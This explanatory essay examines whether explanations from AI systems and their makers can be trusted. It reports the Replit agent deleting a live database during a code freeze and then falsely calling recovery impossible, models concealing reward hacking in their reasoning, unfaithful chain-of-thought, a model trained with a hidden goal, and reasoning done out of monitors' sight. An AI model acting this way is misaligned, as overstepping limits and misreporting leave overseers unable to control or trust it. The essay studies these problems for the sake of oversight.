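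*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on chatbots that included something similar, although its aim was different. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 questions with answers. Some answers were correct and some were false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. Some refusals came without a reason, and others came with the explanation that the system had found too little relevant information or had found conflicting information.

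When 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't significant. Which of the two reasons people read made no difference. The researchers had prompted the models to refuse and then rotated the reasons across the questions, so people were somewhat happier with an explanation even though it wasn't the real reason for the refusal.

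They had no way of knowing this and weren't asked what they thought the cause was. The study also left out policies and technical errors, the two causes a user would most need to tell apart. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) does cover policy, in the form of safety restrictions on what a chatbot will answer. It found that flat refusals drew the worst reactions and partial help the mildest. But it too measured how people felt about a refusal, and a chatbot that failed because of a lost connection could soften its message in the same way.

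### When an explanation stops people checking

Overreliance means accepting what an AI system says when it is wrong. Explanations can increase it by making a wrong answer more persuasive, though they might be expected to reduce it by exposing bad reasoning. Gagan Bansal and his colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

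Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues reported in 2023 that, across five experiments with 731 people, explanations could reduce overreliance when they made checking the system's answer easier than solving the problem alone. This suggests that the nurse is more likely to catch a false report of a wall if the robot displays its depth picture, which she can quickly compare with the open doorway. A paragraph about the robot's navigation software would probably help less, because checking it would take her longer than fetching the supplies herself.

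The newer chatbot experiment shows why people may not check. Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points out of 5 less accurate than true ones, but were more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. People with a stronger desire for definite answers were worse at distinguishing true from false, with a gap of 0.72 points between their accuracy ratings, compared with 0.93 among those more comfortable with uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues also cite a study in which an AI persona made up answers to unanswerable questions about half the time, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

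An explanation can do harm just by removing doubt, because someone who isn't sure may go and check. In the screw-bin experiment, "not sure" was the most common answer after the bare message, at 26 per cent. After the message about the failed action, 90 per cent of responses were either the correct answer or the mistaken one about undetected screws, so at most 10 per cent were "not sure".

### The comparison these experiments leave out

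None of these studies asked people whether a machine was following a rule or had broken down when the two cases looked the same.

| Study | What lay behind the behaviour | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | A fault or an obstacle | Correct cause and remedy |
| LeMasurier and colleagues | An obstacle or a missing part | Correct cause, trust, confidence |
| Hutter and Pradel | A bug in the agent's program | Correct bug |
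| Joshi | An agent's failure | Correct root cause, confidence |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) and Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | A planted bug or none | Willingness to recommend the model |
| *REX* | A deliberate change of plan | Trust, satisfaction, helpfulness |
| Nahar and colleagues | A staged refusal | Satisfaction, perceived accuracy |
| *Let Them Down Easy!* | A safety restriction | Perceptions of the refusal |

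Testing only faults, or only decisions, can make a useless explanation look good. Suppose that a message makes 90 per cent of people say "it's broken", whatever the cause. In an experiment where every robot is broken, the message scores 90 per cent. A fairer measure is

discrimination = P(says "broken" | broken) − P(says "broken" | following a rule)

This message's discrimination is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If a better message led 80 per cent of people to say "broken" when the robot was broken and 20 per cent when it wasn't, its discrimination would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It would still do worse than the first message in the faults-only experiment.

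The missing experiment could show every participant the same video of a robot stopping at an open doorway. The researchers would randomly assign one of three causes: a rule about the ward, a habit from training or a dead depth sensor. Participants would know the possible causes and how common each was. They would then read a message that such a robot could produce. Some would see "Stopped for safety reasons" whatever the cause. Others would see the rule's number, if there was one, and what the sensor had registered. If the sensor was dead, the message would have to report the wall it had falsely detected, because naming the fault would make the causes too easy to tell apart.

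Participants would choose a cause, rate their confidence, and decide whether to collect the supplies at the door, report the habit to the developer or call a technician. Paying them for the right choice would give them a reason to care about it. They should also be able to look up the rule or test the robot at another doorway, though either would take a little time. If a vague message makes people check less often and choose no better, it is causing overreliance. The researchers would need about 93 people per message to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50 to 70 per cent.

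A chatbot version would need refusals with real causes. The researchers could forbid a topic, remove a document the chatbot needs, or disconnect its search tool, and have it open each refusal with the same words. The sensible response would be to appeal against the policy in the first case, look elsewhere for the information in the second, and try again later in the third. The number of people who chose correctly would show whether the rest of the message had helped them.

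## Can an AI system's account of its own behaviour be trusted?

The comparison between actors and observers depends on the assumption that actors know why they acted. Most experiments on robots that explain themselves don't test this assumption, because the researchers write the messages and already know what happened. If a real robot is wrong about its own behaviour, a detailed answer could leave the nurse more confident but more mistaken about what happened.

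### The stockings on the right

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't identify what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the rightmost pair by a wide margin. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

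Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their preferences using general ideas about what makes someone like a thing, such as a finer knit. In several of their experiments, people who had only read about the situation guessed the same influences that participants reported, so the participants may have been guessing too.

They didn't conclude that people know nothing about themselves. A shopper knows that she meant to choose the best pair, even if she is wrong about why it seemed best. Malle and colleagues leave open how much access people have to their own reasons. But the comparison with strangers is also useful for testing whether a machine's account is any more accurate than one an outsider could put together from the same facts.

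### Faithful and plausible

A self-report is an AI system's account of what caused its own behaviour. It is faithful if it gives the actual causes rather than merely plausible ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies this standard to chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that led to the answer.

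An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports the processing that led to the behaviour, even if what it says about the world is false. If the robot's dead sensor registers a wall, "I stopped because there was a wall" is faithful, although there is no wall. "Robots may not enter Ward 6" could be true and still be unfaithful, if the robot stopped because of the sensor and never checked the rule.

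A system that always produces the most plausible reason would give the nurse the same reason whether it was working or broken, so its answer couldn't help her tell the difference. The *Frogger* commentary has this weakness.

### Explanations read off a plan

Some robots can avoid the problem because their designers gave them explicit goals and rules. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a social robot's explanations must accurately represent how it operates, and that an interpretation produced afterwards isn't enough. They propose an architecture in which the robot uses the same principles to choose and justify its actions.

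Suppose the delivery robot plans a route to the bed through the doorway, checks the route against its rules and finds that rule 14 forbids it. The robot stores the rejected route together with the rule. When the nurse asks why it stopped, the software looks up that record and puts it into words. The explanation is faithful because it cites the rule that blocked the route.

Arnold and colleagues say that explanations matter at least as much when something breaks down. A robot might throw an object away on purpose, drop it because it wrongly believed a user had told it to, or lose its grip. They argue that nobody can tell these cases apart without an explicit record of what the robot was trying to do. An investigator who has that record can compare the plan with the movement. If the plan was to hold on and the object fell, the gripper is the most likely cause.

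This only works for causes that the software represents. The robot can report the false wall but not the failed sensor that caused it, unless it has an independent way to test the sensor. It also can't look up a learned habit in its rules, because the habit isn't there. If designers add a language model to make the answers sound more natural, they also have to make sure that the model sticks to the stored entry.

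### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model has no such entry to look up. It produces an explanation the same way as any other text, one word after another. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared one of these explanations with the computation behind it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, traced how some patterns influence others, and altered patterns to see whether the output changed. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). So the model was using the state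 as an intermediate step.

When a language model added 36 and 59, researchers found two computations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that it had to end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, where you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

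Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, its explanation is much like the shoppers' remarks about the stockings. It is a sensible general account of how sums are done, which someone who had never seen the model could have given. The answer and the description of the school method are both correct, so a user would have no reason to suspect that the explanation doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

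In worse examples, the model had to find the cosine of a large number and sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the internal activity did include the step that the model had written down. So the accuracy of a model's account can vary from one problem to another, even when its tone is equally confident.

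### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

Looking inside a model takes a lot of work, so most researchers test faithfulness from outside by introducing a cause that they control. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

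*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Anthropic researchers in the same year, tested six kinds of hint and found lower rates. DeepSeek-R1 revealed its use of the hint 39 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent.

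Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, so the gap between 59 and 39 per cent must come from the hints and the scoring. The type of hint can make an even bigger difference. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Perhaps the model has to argue against a misleading hint, whereas a helpful one fits its conclusion and can go unmentioned. Whatever the reason, a user can't learn much from one overall figure for how honest a model's reasoning is.

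If a model doesn't mention a hint, that is also weak evidence that the hint didn't sway it. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 59 per cent of the cases where the hint swayed it, and never otherwise. The likelihood ratio for a missing mention is then 0.41. Even odds that the hint swayed the model fall to about 2 to 5, so the hint may well have decided the answer.

Hints are artificial, and some researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* asked models pairs of questions that can't both have the same answer, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a consistent lean towards yes suggests that the model would have given that answer anyway and produced the argument to support it.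 The rates of unfaithful reasoning ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are far lower than those from the hint tests, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the hint tests count only cases where a hidden influence was at work, while the paired-question test counts every pair.

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, interpreted the hint tests more hopefully in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Copying a professor's answer takes no thought, so a model can do it without writing anything down. When METR made the hints too hard to use without working through them, the work nearly always appeared in the model's written reasoning. On this view, written reasoning reliably records any work the model can't do without writing it down.

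However, models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One of their tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

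### When training teaches a model to leave things out

Training can also unintentionally make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting how the task is graded) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

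According to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

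Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy seems sensible, but users usually can't find out whether a company has followed it.

### Injected thoughts and accidental words

A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but someone who asks "Why did you do that?" wants a report afterwards. That report can be accurate only if the model has some access to what went on inside it. In this research, "introspection" means that kind of access.

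One way to test whether a model can report on its internal state is to change that state and ask whether the model detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while the model was doing something else. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injection when there hadn't been one.

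In some cases the model reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it can't have worked out the answer by rereading its own text. In those cases it did better than the stocking shoppers. But the researchers warn that some of the description around a correct answer may be made up. For example, a model that called the injected thought unnaturally intense may have taken that idea from the wording of the question.

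The prompt does reveal a lot to the model. The version printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials will contain an injected thought, so it could be right half the time by always answering yes. The researchers deal with this by including trials without an injection and separately scoring whether the model names the right word, which is much harder to guess.

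Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness* comes closest to the nurse's question. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often said it had meant the word, and could give a reason for it.

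Besides judging whether the word fitted the conversation, the model seems to have checked it against its own earlier state, as a person does when she says "I didn't mean that". That check is real evidence of whether an output was deliberate or accidental, but it is easy to fool, since the researchers had caused both the word and the apparent intention. A fault early in a system's processing could also cause both, and the system would then sincerely but wrongly report a decision.

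### Teaching models to explain themselves

If models have a little access to their own workings, training might improve how they report them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, according to preferences the researchers had generated at random. One model might learn to give natural light a lot of weight and noise very little. The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature.

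Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get them right by repeating what people generally want in a flat. The models' reports still matched the weights fairly well. Further training on examples of accurate reports improved them, even for choices that the extra training hadn't covered. This is some of the best evidence that a self-report can be faithful. But the researchers had given the models these preferences, so they could check the reports against them. Nobody has a similar record of the habits a model picks up in ordinary training, so it is harder to know whether models can report those accurately too.

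OpenAI has tried to train models to admit what they did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers had a version of GPT-5 finish a task and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The model earned a reward for an honest report, and nothing in the report could lower its reward for the task. This removes the incentive that seems to have led Google's test model to keep quiet.

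In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess to was higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations. The researchers attributed most of the missed confessions to confusion rather than concealment. This is a problem for users looking for malfunctions, because a system can't confess to a fault it hasn't detected.

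Leaving something out can mislead a user as much as a false reason. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its current models, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose an agent can't find the sales figures for March and writes a sales report without mentioning them. Even if every sentence in the report is true, the manager may assume that the agent judged the figures irrelevant. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so at least part of the problem is that models don't mention obstacles unless asked to.

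### The Replit agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin asked the agent what had happened. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted to running commands without authorisation, said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried it and got the data back.

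| What the agent reported | How somebody could check it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | Look at the database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion |
| A rollback was impossible | Try one | Lemkin recovered the data |
| Some queries had come back empty | Read the record of queries and results | Press accounts give only the agent's word |
| It had panicked | No ordinary record would show this | Unverified |

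The claim about the rollback is the clearest failure, because the agent stated as fact something it evidently hadn't tested. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called recovery impossible, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune, however, says he recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, although the guide was referring to the development environment.

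The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. It sounds like a cause explanation, since nobody chooses to panic, and it can lead the user to see the deletion as a lapse. A person who panics has a racing heart and later remembers the fear. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened inside the agent. An outsider explaining the record in human terms could also have come up with "panicked", so the word fails the test suggested by Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers.

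Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the answers. Tom's Hardware notes that the agent made its fullest admission "when pushed". In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke observes that Lemkin was very hard on the agent and even had it write an apology letter to Replit's support team. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots apologise because they echo what people say in such situations. If so, a request for an apology will tend to produce a confession, with the emotions people expect in one, whatever caused the deletion.

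Masad's response suggests a more ordinary explanation. The freeze seems to have been an instruction in the conversation that no permission setting enforced. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Those changes would make little sense if the agent had already been unable to touch live data during a freeze. This explanation would account for how the deletion was possible and gives a user something to fix, but it doesn't explain why the agent ran that command at that moment. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Masad promised to investigate exactly what had happened.

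Lemkin told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known more about AI, but that he would have challenged what the agent said instead of relying on it.

### What logs and tool records add

A log is a record that software makes as events happen, independently of the agent's own account. In the Replit case, a database log could show which command deleted the data, when it ran, and whether earlier queries had really come back empty. An agent's self-report is only one of its outputs, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

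Logs are most useful for catching false statements about events. If an agent says that the calendar service refused a booking, someone can check the log for the refusal. Logs are much less useful for showing why the agent did something. A deletion command looks the same in the log whether the agent misread its instructions, ignored them or was following a different instruction. A log can also contain a false reply from a tool, such as the incorrect report of a successful edit in the debugging study.

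Logs usually list what a system did, but the nurse wants to know about something the robot didn't do. If the software considered the doorway and rejected it, that step may leave no entry. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes that agents keep a record of restraint, so that people can trace a decision not to act. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but its proposal addresses this problem. An entry reading "route rejected, rule 14" at the moment of the stop would show that the robot was following a rule and that its program hadn't stalled, since a stalled program would have left no entry.

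It also matters who keeps the log. An agent's summary of its own actions is a self-report, even if it is stored as a log. The useful records are those that the database, calendar or door system makes independently of the agent.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, including Anthropic's study of addition, tries to read a model's internal computation directly. It is the only one of these checks that can compare an explanation with the process it is supposed to describe. This research showed that the model had made up a calculation. No log would have shown this, because the model wrote the same kind of text whether or not it had calculated.

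Examining a model's internal workings can also show that an apparent choice is closer to a malfunction. Anthropic found that Claude by default declines to answer questions, on the ground that it doesn't have enough information. When it recognises a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, another internal pattern suppresses the refusal and lets it answer. If a name seems familiar but the model knows nothing else about the person, the pattern can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. The researchers caused this error deliberately by switching on the pattern for known names, which led the model to claim quite consistently that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, plays chess.

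A user who asked the model why it had said this would probably get a plausible reason about Batkin. The better explanation is that the model treated an unknown name as a known one. The researchers changed this cause and the outcome changed with it, which is the evidence that Vaassen's account of explanation requires.

In another experiment, the company trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found internal patterns that corresponded to it. They already knew there was a goal to find, so the experiment does not yet show that the method can discover unknown ones.

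Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method for tracing a model's computation captured only a fraction of that computation even for short prompts, that some of the patterns it found might come from the tools rather than the model, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An agent like Replit's may process many thousands of words before it does something odd. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

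Users can run a simpler version of the same test by changing the suspected cause themselves. Someone who thinks that a chatbot agreed with her only because she gave her opinion first can open a new conversation and leave the opinion out. She needs to try both versions several times, since a model's answers vary anyway. If the answer changes with her opinion, she has found an influence that the chatbot might not have mentioned in its explanation. Lemkin didn't have this option, because repeating the test would have meant risking a live database again.

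## What happens when the organisation behind the system gives the explanation?

The nurse can also phone the hospital's robot manager or the manufacturer. They know whether rule 14 exists, and they can read the logs and compare this robot with others. But they may have something to lose by answering. A manufacturer that admits to a bad batch of sensors may have to replace them, and a manager who admits that a rule was a mistake will have to deal with the complaints.

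Companies that run AI systems have faced this problem in public several times since 2025. Each time, customers noticed a change and argued about whether the company had made it on purpose.

### A login bug presented as company policy

In April 2025, the AI coding assistant Cursor logged users out when they switched between devices. Some wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", who told them that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). eWeek, a technology news site, quotes the email as calling one device per subscription "a core security feature".

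Sam, an AI support bot, had made up the policy. Many subscriptions do limit the number of devices, so customers had little reason to doubt it. Some reported cancelling, which is a sensible response to a rule that makes a product useless to you. If they had known the problem was a bug, they could have waited for a fix.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that this was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and that his team was investigating a bug. He blamed the logouts on a fault in how the software managed sessions, according to a report from The Register in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

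Truell's word settled whether the policy existed, because a company has a policy only if the people in charge adopt one. His word was weaker evidence about the bug, since nobody outside the company could inspect the login system, but users could check whether they stayed logged in after the repair.

Cursor's customers got a false explanation without anyone at the company needing to lie, because the people who knew that there was no policy weren't answering the email.

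### Did Anthropic make Claude worse on purpose?

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first reply, from early September, in which it blamed two bugs and denied ever intentionally lowering quality "as a result of demand or other factors". About a week later, after finding a third bug, Anthropic published a fuller account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

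The earliest of them, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their next messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people had serious trouble while others noticed nothing.

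On 25 August, a faulty setting on another group of servers occasionally made Claude choose words it should almost never choose. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. New code also exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. This fault sometimes kept Claude from considering the most probable next word.

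The Thai greeting is better evidence of a malfunction than any of the company's assurances. Duller answers alone could come from either a bug or a secret switch to a cheaper model, but a company making that switch wouldn't expect Thai to appear in the answers. Anthropic also published code for reproducing the compiler fault and was working with the compiler's developers on a repair, so people outside the company could have contradicted its explanation.

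The claim that Anthropic never lowers quality to save computing power is much harder to check. It covers every decision the company makes, and three bugs don't prove it, because a company can have bugs and lower quality on purpose in the same month. No outsider audited the claim. The published evidence shows that the bugs existed and did damage, but it can't establish that they explain every complaint.

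Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read conversations, particularly those users hadn't reported. So to find the cause, Anthropic needed both its own server records and its customers' examples of bad answers.

### Three causes for one complaint

Claude Code's users complained again in the spring of 2026. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 uses of software tools, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* She found that the agent, which used to read several files before changing anything, had begun to edit sooner and make more mistakes.

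In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026), Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning because users thought Claude was using too many tokens (the units of text that count towards their limits), and had notified them of the change in a pop-up. He also thought Laurenzo had misread part of her data, because Anthropic had hidden some of the model's reasoning without reducing it.

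On 23 April the company published a longer explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which listed three changes.

| What Anthropic changed | What it wanted | What happened | Dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleted old reasoning when a session had been idle for an hour | Cheaper and faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
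| Told the model to keep its messages short | Less wordy output | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3 per cent | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic chose the lower default deliberately, knowing from its own tests that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence. The repeated deletion was a programming fault. The instruction about length was also deliberate, but weeks of testing hadn't revealed how it would affect the code. So a customer who asked whether Anthropic had made Claude worse or Claude had broken could correctly have been told that both had happened.

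The deletion bug also destroyed evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Anthropic writes that Claude kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". If a user asked the agent for its reasons during those two weeks, it no longer had the record.

Laurenzo's files are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but they can't show why. She dated the decline from February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's point about hidden reasoning may account for some of that, as may an early-February feature that let the model decide how much to reason. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people had got used to Claude and were noticing flaws they once overlooked. That could explain some of the annoyance, but not why an agent read fewer files.

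Many customers weren't satisfied. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026), Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, then said some changes were for users' benefit, and only later admitted to engineering missteps. Some users still believed the real cause was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure but still denied degrading its models on purpose, and no public evidence settles the dispute.

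Part of the disagreement is about what "model" means. "We never intentionally degrade our models" appears in the same post as the account of the lower default. Both statements can be true if "model" means only the trained system, not the settings of the product built on it. A programmer who had been getting worse code from the system would probably not think of that distinction.

### Decisions that users could mistake for failures

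In September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers noticed that they weren't always getting answers from the model they had picked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they accused OpenAI of secretly switching them to inferior models.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the switching in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was testing a system that could pass messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a model designed to handle them with extra care. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

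The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that users had identified one of the replacement models as "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI had announced this sort of routing earlier that month, but for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than sensitive topics. Turley's statement confirmed that users were right on the main question, because the company had decided to switch models. Whether the replacement was worse depends on what a person wanted from it.

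Telling people only when they ask helps those who already suspect a switch. Someone who merely finds ChatGPT stiff and cautious one evening may suppose that she phrased her question badly. The answer also has to come from ChatGPT, so it is useful only if OpenAI has connected it to a record of which model is running. (A language model's unaided word about itself isn't reliable enough.)

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, included a paragraph on requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explains that the model would still answer these requests, but that Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers without telling the user. Fable's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity instead visibly passed the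 user to a less powerful model.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It defended them as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. This defence has some merit, since a rule-breaker who sees a refusal knows to try different wording. But researchers and developers, including several who work on AI safety, objected within hours. The company then made the limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

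Nobody had to investigate whether the behaviour was deliberate, because Anthropic disclosed in the system card that some weak answers were. But a user couldn't tell from the card whether a particular weak answer was one of them. For most people a poor answer was still almost certainly an ordinary mistake, but anyone building the infrastructure to train large models now had reason to suspect every poor answer, including the ordinary mistakes. The limits are also hard to reconcile with the company's statement in April that it never intentionally degraded its models.

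### Shadowbans and outages

People who post on social media have had this problem for much longer. They call it a "shadowban" when a platform reduces the reach of someone's posts without telling them. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022) reports that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged more clearly than other companies that they reduce the reach of posts that come close to breaking their rules. But EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022) notes that platforms generally deny shadowbanning, often using an older, narrower definition. When users report it, platforms have blamed technical glitches, unengaging posts or chance.

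A user can't easily refute any of these explanations. In a representative American survey from 2022, 44 per cent of those who thought they had been shadowbanned had inferred it from a drop in engagement, and 42 per cent had looked for their posts from a second account. A shadowban, a glitch or a dull video could each reduce views, so it is hard to tell from a drop which one caused it.

Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, describes "black box gaslighting", in which a platform can use outsiders' assumption that it knows its own algorithms best to make users doubt what they have correctly worked out. This is a stronger charge than secrecy because, besides keeping users ignorant, the platform undermines knowledge they already had. The concept doesn't show that any given denial by a platform is false, and users can be wrong too.

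On 22 January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to new owners, one of them led by an ally of President Trump. Within days, users reported that videos critical of the government or of immigration raids got no views or wouldn't upload. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reports that the company blamed a power outage at a data centre, which it said had caused bugs such as creators seeing zero views on videos that people had watched.

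Eight academics tested the two explanations in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*. Political censorship should have affected only political videos, while a power failure should have affected videos on every topic. They tracked public posts containing words such as "ice" (the immigration agency) and "trump", along with "recipe" and "oscar". On 25 January, posts on all of these topics dropped almost to zero, and mentions of the immigration agency and of two people shot in Minneapolis recovered about a day later. There was also a severe winter storm in the area where Oracle, one of the new owners, has some of its data centres.

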